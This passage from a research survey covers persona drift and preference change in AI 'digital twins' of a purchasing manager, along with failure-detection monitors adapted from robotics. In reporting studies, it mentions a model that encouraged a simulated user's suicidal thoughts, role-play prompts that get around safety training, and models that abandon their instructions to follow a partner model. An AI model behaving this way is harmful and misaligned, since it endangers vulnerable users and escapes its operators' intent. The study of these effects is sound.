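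The researchers then tracked this number through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another language model as the user. The models stayed near the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or pressed them about their own nature. In one example, Llama ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. The content of the user's latest message predicted fairly well where the next reply would fall on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77).

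In one of the paper's examples, the model Qwen was told to play a broker who helps people trade on inside information. Questions about the broker's background moved it away from the assistant end, while requests for explanations moved it back. After enough explanations, it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the attempts, though it had consistently answered earlier unethical questions. A long series of practical purchase requests might likewise turn the manager's twin back into an ordinary assistant.

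Lu and colleagues also developed activation capping, which stops a model from moving too far from the assistant end. It changes the activations h at a given layer by the rule

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection onto it, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If the projection is 3, the rule adds 2v and raises it to 5. If the projection is 7, nothing changes. Capping 8 layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama cut harmful replies to prompts that use role-play to get around safety training by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability.

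Capping would be the wrong remedy for a twin because it holds a model to its assistant character, which would probably make the manager's twin more agreeable and less like her. Builders might be able to find a direction for one person's character instead, but Lu and colleagues leave richer profiles of preferences and values to future work.

### Drift away from the assistant

Models don't always drift toward the assistant persona during practical work. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions in which people had worked with AI agents, mostly on software. They copied a session at a chosen point, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as its favorite programming language, and then discarded the copy. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. One model said it had no preferences after the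 filler but chose Python after the real session.

A comparison of 23 models on one session rated how assistant-like their answers were on a scale from 0 to 3. Seventeen models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the session's real text than after filler. The difference often appeared at the earliest point tested and didn't grow steadily afterwards. Compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of a session with a summary, didn't reliably remove the difference. A quarterly restart would be more thorough, because no summary of the assistant's own work would remain in its input.

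These results seem to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps a model close to its usual character. But Lu and colleagues measured activations during short coding conversations, whereas Ding and colleagues asked personal questions after up to several hours of work. Text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the drift doesn't seem to depend on the history of a particular session.

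### When the other party is also a model

A purchasing twin might spend much of its day negotiating with a supplier's sales agent. In experiments by Li, Liu and colleagues, a model gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow its partner's.

Ko and Geiping (2026) studied this in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, using 20-turn debates on controversial topics. They first had each model debate a copy of itself and turned the replies into embeddings. Each model's debates ended in a characteristic region of the embedding space, which Ko and Geiping call an attractor. The regions remained distinct when the researchers stopped assigning sides. Claude Haiku, for example, kept commenting on the conversation itself.

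They then paired different models. To measure how far model A moved toward model B, they calculated

α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

where s_A and s_B are the models' final replies when each debates itself, and m is A's final reply when it debates B. A value of 0 means that A didn't move toward its partner, and 1 means that it moved the full distance. The average was 0.27 for Claude Haiku and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano, so the influence was far from equal. Across 17 pairs, the two models' final replies were 23.6% closer together on average than when each model debated itself. Models also moved in directions that had nothing to do with their partner's usual region.

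Opinions changed less predictably than style. Several models softened the position they had been told to defend, and GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal sometimes became more supportive of it. Grok 4.1 kept a strong position throughout. A twin that gives up an assigned position this easily would negotiate poorly for a stubborn manager, though these models were debating public policy rather than negotiating a price.

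### How the explanations fit together

None of the three explanations covers all the results. Assigned personas still faded when Luz de Araujo and colleagues used fixed user messages, which gave the models no partner with a character of its own to imitate. A return to the trained assistant can't explain why coding agents began to state personal preferences. Fading attention to the instruction doesn't explain why the subject of the conversation matters so much.

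A plausible account combining the three explanations is that recent text competes with the original instruction, and the kind of text determines what replaces the character. The model would return to its assistant persona when given practical requests and become more like its partner when the partner is talkative. This is a guess, because none of these experiments tested the explanations against each other.

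### Reminders and re-insertion

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared remedies that need no access to a model's internals. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, four language models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54.

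The researchers tried giving a two-sentence reminder to stay in character, repeating the full character description, and giving instructions tailored to the behavior that had changed. A separate model wrote the tailored instructions after comparing the student's latest ratings with the first ones. The researchers applied the remedies either at fixed times or when the score had moved far enough from its starting value.

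| Remedy | First score | Last score | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Reminder, fixed times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Re-insertion, fixed times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Re-insertion, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Behavior-specific instruction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column covers only the period after the second rating, when the remedies could take effect. Over the whole conversation, the score still fell by 7.7 points with tailored instructions, and by 19.9 without any remedy. Waiting for drift before applying a remedy was no better overall than using a timetable, and re-inserting a description on a timetable requires neither a monitor nor the manager.

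The benefit of re-insertion was brief. With re-insertion at fixed times, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points across intervals with a re-insertion and fell by 5.2 across intervals without one, although the second figure includes the early decline before the first re-insertion. Each insertion stayed in the model's input for only one reply, so leaving it there might work better.

The result probably overstates how well tailored instructions work. The model that wrote them could see the same 18 symptom ratings that determined the final score, so its instructions may have raised the score without making the student's behavior more convincing. Some of the decline could also be natural, since a real student who has already described losing their homework has less reason to mention it again. The study had no human conversations for comparison.

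Ding and colleagues had more success with a single short exchange that reminded the model of its identity and showed it how to answer. This restored the usual assistant style in nearly all the models they measured, and the effect didn't noticeably fade during the test. But their control exchanges suggest that the interruption itself resets the model's tone, whatever the reminder contains. Returning a model to its trained character is also presumably easier than keeping it in an unusual one.

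### Fine-tuning on real officials

In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) fine-tuned three models on transcripts of human demonstrators, who were named officials from a US appeals court, a school board in Virginia and a district council in New Zealand. The models then simulated whole meetings. One type of classifier judged whether a remark could have come from the intended official, and another picked the most likely speaker. To measure drift, the researchers compared the first and last tenths of each meeting.

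| Model | Remarks that pass as the official's | Remarks attributed to the right official | Change in attribution from start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, prompt only | 26% | 16% | −18 points |
| GPT-OSS, fine-tuned | 51% | 23% | −5 points |
| Llama, prompt only | 38% | 20% | −4 points |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 58% | 28% | −9 points |
| Qwen, prompt only | 33% | 15% | −10 points |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 56% | 31% | +10 points |

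Fine-tuning clearly made the imitations more convincing, but its effect on drift was mixed. Attribution held up better for two of the models and worse for Llama, though these changes have standard errors of 2 to 13 points. The results were somewhat better when labels were added for what each remark does, such as proposing a motion. Attribution then changed little for Llama and improved slightly for the other two.

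The simulations also kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of each meeting, which is a few minutes of talk. The models therefore never had to stay in character through the long histories that caused trouble in the other experiments. Keeping histories short may be a useful way to stop a persona from fading, but a purchasing twin with so little memory could forget an order it placed that morning.

### From vampires to a purchasing manager

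In these experiments, only Merrill and Srivastava had models imitate real people, all of them officials. The other models played fictional characters, followed written instructions or had no assigned character beyond the usual assistant, so the results may not carry over to a twin of the manager.

The purchasing manager's twin might drift less, because she already resembles the default assistant in many ways. Vampires and comic bosses are very unlike an office assistant, so a model playing one has further to drift. Leins and colleagues left out students with mild symptoms because earlier work had found almost no drift in them.

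However, anything the twin did lose would be what distinguishes the manager from other managers, and twins capture little of that to begin with. A model can also draw on its training text to play a famous character, whereas the manager's character exists only in the data her company supplies. Her twin's drift could therefore be smaller but harder to notice, because a slightly more accommodating manager is still believable, unlike a vampire who talks like a customer-service agent.

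People change during long conversations too. The manager may be curt with a supplier at first and friendly an hour later, and a twin that stayed curt would also be a poor copy. To tell drift from faithful imitation, researchers would need recordings of the same person in equally long conversations. None of these studies followed a real person's twin through a long history and compared its decisions with the person's own.

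### A stable twin can still be wrong

Most remedies for drift try to keep a model's behavior as it was early on, which may already be inaccurate. Suppose the manager approves 60% of monitor requests, while her twin approves 80% on its first day and 90% after a month. Bringing the twin back to 80% would remove all the drift but still leave it 20 percentage points above her rate. If the twin had drifted down to 70%, the same remedy would make it less like her by widening the gap from 10 points to 20.

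Leins and colleagues take each student's first rating as the target and warn that "stability is not validity." *SPASM* (2026), a paper on simulated conversations, also measures drift from a model's own first answers. A low score on either measure means the character hasn't changed, whether or not it was accurate in the first place.

A company could instead take its targets from the manager's log. If the log shows that she approves 60% of monitor requests, tailored instructions could push the twin toward that figure rather than its own first-day rate. The twin might match her rate but still approve the wrong requests, so the instructions would also need her reasons for refusing, and she would have to check them before handover.

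## When the imitated person changes and the copy does not

Suppose the company prevents persona drift, so that a year after handover the purchasing assistant answers every request exactly as it would have on its first day. It may still disagree with the manager more often than before if she has changed her mind. The assistant has made no new error, and retesting it on her old decisions would give the same score.

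### How far a frozen copy can fall behind

The numbers in this example are invented. At handover, the assistant agrees with the manager on 90% of requests. Each week, a random 1% of her preferences change for good. Where a preference has changed, the assistant still gives her answer 30% of the time, since a manager who has turned against second monitors will still replace a broken one. After t weeks,

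agreement = 0.90 × 0.99ᵗ + 0.30 × (1 − 0.99ᵗ)

where 0.99ᵗ is the share of her preferences that haven't changed. After 52 weeks that share is 59%, and agreement has fallen to about 66%. The table varies the two assumptions about change.

| Preferences that change each week | Match on changed preferences | 13 weeks | 26 weeks | 52 weeks | 104 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 83% | 76% | 66% | 51% |
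| 1% | 60% | 86% | 83% | 78% | 71% |
| 0.25% | 30% | 88% | 86% | 83% | 76% |

The example assumes that every change is permanent. If a budget scare makes the manager strict for a month, the copy's agreement with the manager should recover once the scare passes.

### How fast people's preferences change

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) recorded real people's preferences before and after events in their lives. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys, each time rating 52 everyday preferences on subjects from food to risk. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, named six preferences it might affect, and rated those before and after.

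Of 470 events that took place or were under way, 17.5% changed people's preferences, which the researchers defined as moving two to five of the six ratings by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The share rises to 46% if the threshold is two points and falls to 7% if it is four.

These figures imply that at least 7.6% of the event-linked ratings moved by three points or more within two weeks, much faster than the 1% a week in the example. But this probably overstates how fast preferences change in general, because participants chose preferences they expected the event to affect, and people answer somewhat inconsistently even when nothing has happened. Li and colleagues left out canceled or postponed events, which could have shown how much of the movement was ordinary inconsistency. Almost all the participants were also under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.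 The study shows that reported preferences can move a long way within weeks, but a company can't use it to estimate how fast a purchasing manager's judgment changes over a year.

### Models that keep using the old preference

A twin that can read the manager's recent messages might detect that she has changed. Li and colleagues used 360 simulated users to test whether language models can infer such changes. Their program stores each preference as one value from a short list and links it to related preferences. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing two to five linked preferences. Language models then write six months of conversations between the user and an assistant. The user mentions the event without stating the new preference, although later conversations may express it.

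In one example, a restaurant owner going through a breakup likes to be comforted with stories. After several events, including a fire at her restaurant, she prefers step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, she asks for a "confidence jolt", and the model being tested must choose among five replies. One tells a story, and another gives her three steps for the next day.

Across 25 models, average accuracy was 25.1% on changed preferences and 27.9% on unchanged ones. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history. When the 25 models answered wrongly, they chose the old preference 29.2% of the time, slightly more than the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. The excess comes mainly from the quarter of the questions that OpenAI's o3 generated, where the rate was 38.2%. On questions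 from the other two generators, it was close to 25%.

A smaller experiment gives stronger evidence that models fail to infer changes. Li and colleagues asked two newer models 200 questions about changed preferences and varied what the models could read.

| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full six-month history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
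| The relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| Its own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, so finding the evidence wasn't the main difficulty. With only the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra chose the old preference on 76 of the 200 questions and the current one on 54. Both models did worse when they wrote notes, even though the researchers had told them to record any preference that changed. In a separate check of 60 questions, human annotators picked the intended new preference 85% of the time, but the researchers had told them the old one and pointed them to the right conversation.

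An agent trained to imitate a manager's purchasing decisions might therefore learn more from one sentence, such as "I no longer approve second monitors," than from months of the manager's email.

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses more than a million real likes, skips and other actions on social media, covering 200 users over 30 days. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset creates each user by pooling about ten people with similar interests and resampling their actions. An apparent change of taste may therefore partly reflect the mixing of several people.

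A language model infers each user's preferences from these actions. An explicit action, such as a like, adds one point to a preference, and an implicit one, such as watching a video to the end, adds half a point. A long-term preference needs 20 points if the evidence is explicit or 50 if it is implicit. A short-term interest, such as planning a trip, needs three points and later expires. The system treats an isolated contradiction as noise and a repeated one as a possible change in preference.

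Jiang and colleagues tested eight combinations of model and memory on questions asked after a preference had changed or a short-term interest had expired. Scores ranged from 57% to 80%, but they don't show how often a model relied on the old preference. GPT-5.5 scored 80% with a running written summary of the user, 73% with the full history, and 57% with a searchable memory. But when it had to rank posts before and after a short-term interest expired, it did worse with the summary than with the full history (46% against 56%). Summaries are therefore not reliably better or worse for tracking changes in a person.

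*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made the task closer to purchasing by having agents order deliveries and book travel for 56 simulated users. Between tasks, users could gain, change or lose preferences. Lost preferences may be especially hard to notice in real life, because if the manager stops caring whether a laptop comes from her favorite supplier, she may never mention the supplier again. Chen and colleagues found that existing memory systems often failed to turn stored information into better performance.

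### Can an imitator learn to keep learning?

People also change because they learn. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that imitation can't teach a system to keep learning as a person does. His main example is a program that learns the video game *Breakout* by trial and error. As it plays, it changes its weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine its behavior.

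A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, could be trained to predict the program's moves as the program improves over a million iterations. It could then play with its weights frozen. If the original program kept running, it could discover strategies that appear nowhere in the record. Byrnes expects that the transformer would not, even if its input contained every move so far.

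The program learns by changing its weights, and the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of these changes while its own weights stay fixed. An ideal imitator that could consider every possible algorithm would find the program's learning rule and run it, but no real computer can consider them all. Byrnes argues that, in practice, the only way to know what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run those steps. A system that runs them is learning by that algorithm and no longer by imitation.

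Byrnes applies this to a person called Joe. A language model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying an established branch of mathematics. It can't imitate Joe's learning process well enough to follow him through years of building a field that its training data doesn't cover.

Several commenters object that models can learn in context, adapting to the text they are given without changing their weights. One argues that a model can write down an insight and reason from it later, so it isn't limited to what it can work out in a single pass through the network. Byrnes replies with a thought experiment in which developers remove all linear algebra from a model's training data and then give the model linear algebra textbooks. He predicts that the model couldn't build on them, because it would have to make sense of the unfamiliar concepts again for every word it wrote, and it would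 understand its own notes no better than the textbooks. The commenter thinks further training could teach a model to write explanations that it can use quickly. Nobody had run the experiment when they wrote.

Other commenters blame the transformer's design rather than imitation. One points out that a transformer with D layers can do at most on the order of D learning steps in a single pass, however long its input. A network that carries a memory from each step to the next doesn't have this limit. Another commenter trained a small network of that type to imitate an algorithm that learns which of several slot machines pays best. The training runs lasted 50 steps, and the network kept learning until step 100. This is a very small counterexample to a literal reading of the post's title. Byrnes accepts that a huge network with such a memory could in principle imitate another learning algorithm,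 but doubts that training would ever produce one.

Retraining is the most practical alternative. One commenter suggests letting a model learn from its context for a few months, then adding the successful results to the next training run. Byrnes leaves open whether such a system would work, but says its continual learning would come from the retraining loop, not from imitation.

For the purchasing manager, a lack of data is probably a bigger obstacle than the one Byrnes describes. A language model already has the concepts it needs to represent her turn against second monitors. But retraining the assistant on her current judgment requires her current decisions, which the company stops collecting after a complete handover, and the assistant's own successful purchases can't replace them.

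If an assistant keeps learning, the tests it passed before handover can also become outdated. Chan warns in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single model that doesn't change.

### Which version of the manager to copy

The company has to decide which version of the manager the assistant should match. Suppose that after handover she moves to the finance department, where she becomes stricter about spending. Meanwhile, a batch of chairs from her usual supplier falls apart, but she never hears about it. An employee then requests ten more of the same chairs.

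| Version of the manager | Her decision | When a company might want it | What can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At handover | Approve | Her earlier wishes are the ones that count | Records from before handover |
| Now | Refuse, because the chairs cost too much | She is still responsible for the budget | Her answer when someone asks |
| As she would have developed in the job | Approve, but from another supplier | The company wants the experience she would have gained | Nothing directly, because this manager doesn't exist |

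A frozen assistant can at best match the manager as she was at handover. Retraining it on her current decisions would make it imitate her as she is now, so the company should decide which version of her it wants the assistant to imitate before it decides whether to retrain.

The manager as she is now is the easiest to consult, but she may be a poor model if she hasn't handled a purchase request for a year. The manager as she would be if she had kept handling requests is probably closest to what people mean by "keep doing it the way she would," but she is also the hardest to define. If the assistant has overspent, the company must decide whether to imagine her working with the budget as the assistant left it, or with the budget she would have had if she had made all the decisions herself.

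### Matching a range of possible lives

Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, tries to define success for a copy of the person as she would have developed. Events shape people, so even a perfect copy would diverge from the original once they began to have different experiences. The original would also have turned out differently if other things had happened to her. Brunet therefore calls it a "category error" to compare a copy's behavior after six months with what the person actually did. The copy should instead match the probabilities of her possible responses, given her history and situation:

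P(response | history, context)

Brunet calls this climate fidelity. Forecasters can describe the range of weather to expect next year, even though they can't predict the weather on a particular day.

Climate fidelity can rank copies differently from simple agreement. A twin that always says yes can agree with an inconsistent person more often than she agrees with herself, as in the earlier example of a normalized score above 100%. But it doesn't match her climate, because it would have to say no as often as she does.

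Nobody ever observes the full range of the manager's possible lives. Brunet acknowledges this and says researchers would have to estimate that range from a limited number of repeated questions and a model of her, and report the model's assumptions. A few dozen comparable requests might distinguish an approval rate of 70% from one of 90%. But the manager would answer all of them after living through the same year, so her answers couldn't show what she would have decided after a different one. This makes the standard easy to abuse, because someone could defend almost any odd decision by the twin as one she might have come to make.

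"Category error" also seems too strong when a company wants the manager's current judgment. Her actual decisions are then the right comparison, as long as the company allows for her inconsistency.

Brunet also conjectures that copies will lack habits that people acquire by living with their mistakes. A manager who is stuck with a bad contract for three years will probably read the next one more carefully. If an operator can undo an assistant's mistakes, and the assistant's behavior reflects this, it may never develop the same caution. The quarterly restarts suggested earlier could have this disadvantage. The conjecture is untested, and it is wrong if a system can easily imitate caution with nothing at stake.

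No study seems to have followed a copy of a named person for months. Brunet knows of no published work in which judges interacted with a copy of a person for weeks or months to find out when they would detect it. Li and colleagues followed real people for 13 weeks but didn't build copies of them. Brunet proposes an experiment lasting up to six months in which strangers, colleagues and people close to the originals judge the same copies. The researchers would also measure the originals repeatedly to learn how much they change over the same period.

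### When the copy changes the person

In the invented example, the manager's changes of mind are unrelated to the assistant, but the assistant may cause some of them. For example, it might wrongly approve standing desks, and she might stop objecting after a year of seeing colleagues use them. If she changed her mind like this on half of the requests where the two disagreed at handover, and nothing else changed, agreement would rise from 90% to 95% even though the assistant had not improved.

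The assistant's influence on the manager could also make the two behave less alike. If the assistant spends most of each quarter's budget in the first month, the manager may become stricter than she ever was.

There is some evidence that ordinary chatbots have such influence. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) cite research in which talking to language models altered people's opinions and beliefs or shifted their goals. They are particularly concerned about subtle persuasion spread over many conversations, which is harder to detect than manipulation in a single one. The controlled studies they describe lasted three to twelve weeks and mostly examined loneliness, dependence and people's relationships with a chatbot, so these studies are only indirect evidence about a twin that makes decisions at work.

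Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people can lose skills they hand over to a machine. A manager who stops making purchasing decisions may get worse at them. Her current judgment would then be a poorer standard for the assistant, partly because she handed those decisions to it.

A twin's behavior can also change its record of the person. *AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai et al., 2026) describes a system that keeps updating a 22-part profile of a twin's owner, covering traits such as agreeableness and loneliness. The system uses the twin's simulated interactions as further evidence for the profile. To update a numerical trait, it averages the old estimate and the latest observation, each weighted by the inverse of its variance.

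For example, suppose the profile puts the manager's agreeableness at 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a variance of 0.1, and a new conversation gives an estimate of 0.8 with the same variance. Combining them raises the profile's estimate to 0.6 and lowers its variance to 0.05. This is reasonable if the manager took part in the conversation. But if her twin took part instead, and had drifted toward an ordinary polite assistant, the estimate has moved halfway toward the twin's error while its variance has fallen.

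The formula also assumes that the trait doesn't change, so each new observation counts for less than the one before. After nine observations with the same variance, a tenth moves the estimate only one eleventh of the way toward the new value, even if the manager has changed. Using only her own words as evidence would keep the twin from treating its own output as evidence about her, and giving older evidence less weight would let the profile follow her as she changes.

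## Signs of divergence that can be read without the person

If the manager has moved to another department, or will answer only a few questions a year, the company can still record every request the assistant receives and every decision it makes and, if it runs the model itself, the model's internal activity. Any of these can provide a warning signal that triggers an alarm when it crosses a threshold, though none directly measures how well the assistant's decisions agree with the manager's. Most of the evidence on such alarms comes from robots, whose failures are usually easy to recognize afterwards.

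### Unfamiliar inputs

A simple signal is the distance between a new input and the training data. If x is the new input, μ the average training input and Σ a matrix describing how the training inputs vary, the Mahalanobis distance is

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

For a single number, the Mahalanobis distance is how many standard deviations the number is from the average. If the laptops in the manager's log cost $1,200 on average with a standard deviation of $200, a $2,000 laptop has a distance of 4. With several numbers, the distance is also large for unusual combinations, such as an order for 40 laptops when only $3,000 remains in the budget.

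Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, developed a learned version called logpZO for robots that imitate human operators. They train a network on observations from successful demonstrations to convert each observation O into random noise. For a new observation, they compute

Z = O + f(O), score = ‖Z‖²

where f(O) is the network's estimate of the change needed to turn O into noise. A familiar observation should give ordinary noise, while an unfamiliar one tends to give values far from zero and so a high score.

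The score depends only on what the robot observes, so it can't detect a wrong action in a familiar scene until the consequences become visible. It can also flag harmless novelty. Xu and colleagues gave a green towel to a robot that had learned to wipe up spills with white and gray ones, and one of its policies still succeeded in 38 of 50 runs. A purchasing assistant might likewise handle an unfamiliar brand of keyboard as the manager would.

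### Disagreement and confidence

Another signal is disagreement among separately trained imitators, which ThriftyDAgger uses to decide when to request help. After handover, a company could run five versions of its assistant and raise an alarm when their decisions differ by more than a set amount.

In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) measured how well disagreement among five policies separated unsafe moments from safe ones on a robot arm trained on human demonstrations to pick up candy. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that disagreement is higher at a random unsafe moment than at a random safe one, was 0.525, barely better than guessing. When the robot failed in situations like those in its training data, the five policies tended to choose the same wrong action. Five assistants trained on one purchasing log would also all be missing what the log leaves out, including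 everything the manager learned by phone.

Disagreement among actions sampled from a single policy can help detect failure. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on failure detection for general-purpose robot policies, sampled ten actions at each step. In simulation, the variation among them detected failures with an average AUC of about 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. But on a real robot, four measures of the policy's confidence in its own output did poorly, with AUCs between 0.46 and 0.59.

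The table uses invented numbers to show why a familiar request and a confident decision don't prove that the assistant agrees with the manager. It sorts 300 purchase requests by whether either signal raises an alarm and whether the assistant decides as the manager would.

| | Assistant decides as she would | Assistant decides differently |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar request, high confidence: no alarm | 255, such as replacing a broken keyboard | 30, such as approving a second monitor after she has turned against them |
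| Unfamiliar request or low confidence: alarm | 9, such as refusing a drone | 6, such as approving the drone |

Only 6 of the 36 disagreements trigger an alarm, and 9 of the 15 alarms are false. The 30 missed disagreements include cases where the log was misleading or the manager has changed her mind, and neither makes a request look unusual.

### Failure detectors for robots

*SAFE* trains a small network to detect failures, using complete runs labeled as successes or failures. At each step, the network takes the numbers in the policy's last layer, before the policy turns them into a movement, and produces a failure score. On a real arm, the researchers collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks and kept three tasks out of training. The AUC was 0.87 on new runs of the training tasks and 0.64 on the three new tasks. A version of logpZO adapted to use the same internal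 activity scored 0.64 on the training tasks and 0.52 on the new ones.

The detector sometimes raised an alarm before a person watching the video thought anything had gone wrong. On one simulated benchmark, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) warn that the alarm can come too early or too late because the training labels mark every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the part where the robot is still doing well. They instead have people mark when the robot stops making progress, but only in the runs where the detector is least certain. This improved detection for all three policies they tested.

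Other detectors learn only from successes. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, trained a model to predict what a surgical robot's camera should show a few steps later, given the recent images and the commanded movements. A large difference between the prediction and the image raises an alarm. The robot had learned four tasks, including picking up a needle, from one human operator. This method should detect a needle slipping from the gripper, but it may miss a wrong command that the robot carries out normally.

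Ahmed and Begum's monitor predicts whether the robot will be able to see, recognize and grasp the object for the rest of the run. They trained it on about 500 runs in a simulated copy of the scene, about 40% of which failed. Reward-DAgger's alarm, which triggers human help, uses a separate model's estimate of task progress. Li and colleagues found it more accurate than the alarms from *SAFE* and logpZO on each of four simulated tasks.

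The next table summarizes these results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing scores 50%.

| Detector | Learns from failed runs? | Result | Timing of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, real robot | Yes | AUC of 0.87 on familiar tasks, 0.64 on new ones | In some simulated tests, before a person noticed |
| Xu and colleagues, best score in each test | No | Balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation, 74% on real robots | On average, before a successful run would have ended |
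| Huang and colleagues, wrist camera | No | 93.4% of failures caught, false alarms in 4.7% of successes | 0.98 seconds after the failure began |
| Ahmed and Begum | Yes, simulated ones | 0.84% of unsafe cases missed, 1.58% false alarms | 0.41 seconds in advance |
| Li and colleagues | Only to choose its settings | Balanced accuracy of at least 96% on each task at the best setting | Depends on the setting |

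The rows can't be ranked against each other, because the tests differ greatly in difficulty. Huang and colleagues deliberately caused 230 of their 320 failures, for example by opening the gripper. Ahmed and Begum kept objects within 5 centimeters and 30 degrees of their positions in the demonstrations.

An alarm also seldom identifies the cause of a new kind of failure. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a detector classified failures on a real robot with 54% accuracy in familiar cases and 22% in unfamiliar ones, where guessing would give 20%.

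All of these detectors look for failure at a task, so they don't flag a robot that succeeds in a way its operator never would. A company could adapt the method by recording which of the assistant's decisions the manager overrules while she still reviews them, then training a detector to predict those overrulings from the assistant's internal activity. The detector would then look for disagreement with her instead of bad purchases. None of these papers tested this, and the results on new tasks suggest it would work much less well on new kinds of request.

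### Choosing a threshold with conformal calibration

A score becomes an alarm only once someone chooses a threshold. Conformal calibration sets it so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate α. Huang and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. They collect N successful runs that the detector hasn't learned from.
2. They record the highest score in each run and sort these N peaks from lowest to highest.
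3. They use the peak at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

Suppose the company has 39 weeks in which the manager reviewed everything and found nothing to overrule, and it accepts false alarms in 5% of such weeks. The threshold is the 38th-lowest weekly peak (40 × 0.95 = 38), which is the second-highest of the 39. If the next good week is like the other 39, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the combined ranking. Only the top two places raise an alarm, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 40, or 5%.

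*SAFE* and Xu et al. vary the threshold during the run because some stages naturally have higher scores. This gives a similar guarantee with the same limits.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that such calibration doesn't ensure that a detector catches failures, and that its guarantee on false alarms holds only on average over many possible calibration sets. The company has only one set, covering 39 weeks. For about nine in ten sets of that size, the true false-alarm rate would lie between 1% and 12%.

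The calculation also requires exchangeability, meaning that the new week could have been any of the 40. If a supplier doubles its prices, every later week may score above the threshold even when the assistant decides exactly as the manager would. Developers can't calibrate on the new conditions in advance. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes the same problem for robots, where unseen tasks aren't available at calibration time.

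Failure detectors can raise too many false alarms when conditions differ from those used for calibration. *SAFE* calibrated detectors on familiar tasks and tested them on new ones, and false alarms exceeded the target rate on three of five benchmarks. Xu and colleagues calibrated detectors on ordinary runs and then changed the starting conditions, for instance by crumpling a towel the robot had to fold. In some tests, the detectors flagged most runs as failures, including nearly all the successful ones.

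Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested the *SAFE* detector on real robots facing new objects, clutter and different lighting. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of failures caught. For one policy, the detector scored 0.41, while calling every run a failure would have scored 0.73. Adding runs with altered scenes and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data raised the detector's score to 0.54, and adding them to the training data alone raised it to 0.58, both still below 0.73. For a second policy, the same additions raised the detector's score from slightly below what always predicting failure would have scored to above it. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee.

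Recalibrating on successful runs from the new conditions can help with a robot, because an observer can see whether the towel is folded. After handover, though, nobody can tell which weeks the assistant matched the manager, so the company's calibration data only gets older. If the company recalibrated on the assistant's recent weeks instead, a slow drift would become part of the baseline and never raise an alarm.

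### Asking the model in a separate call

A language model can answer questions about what it would do, so a company can repeat the same probe questions and watch for changes. *SPASM* applies this to invented characters. Its researchers ask a model about its character's concerns, emotions and motivations before a conversation and again at intervals during it. They convert the answers to embeddings and compute

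drift = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(A_t))

where A₀ is the answer before the conversation, A_t the answer at turn t, and E the embedding. Two embeddings that point in the same direction give a drift of 0, and a cosine of 0.85 gives 0.15.

If a probe question about the manager's priorities stays in the conversation, it may remind the twin to act like her, which would change the behavior being measured. The company should therefore ask it in a separate call, using a disposable copy of the conversation history, as Ding and colleagues did.

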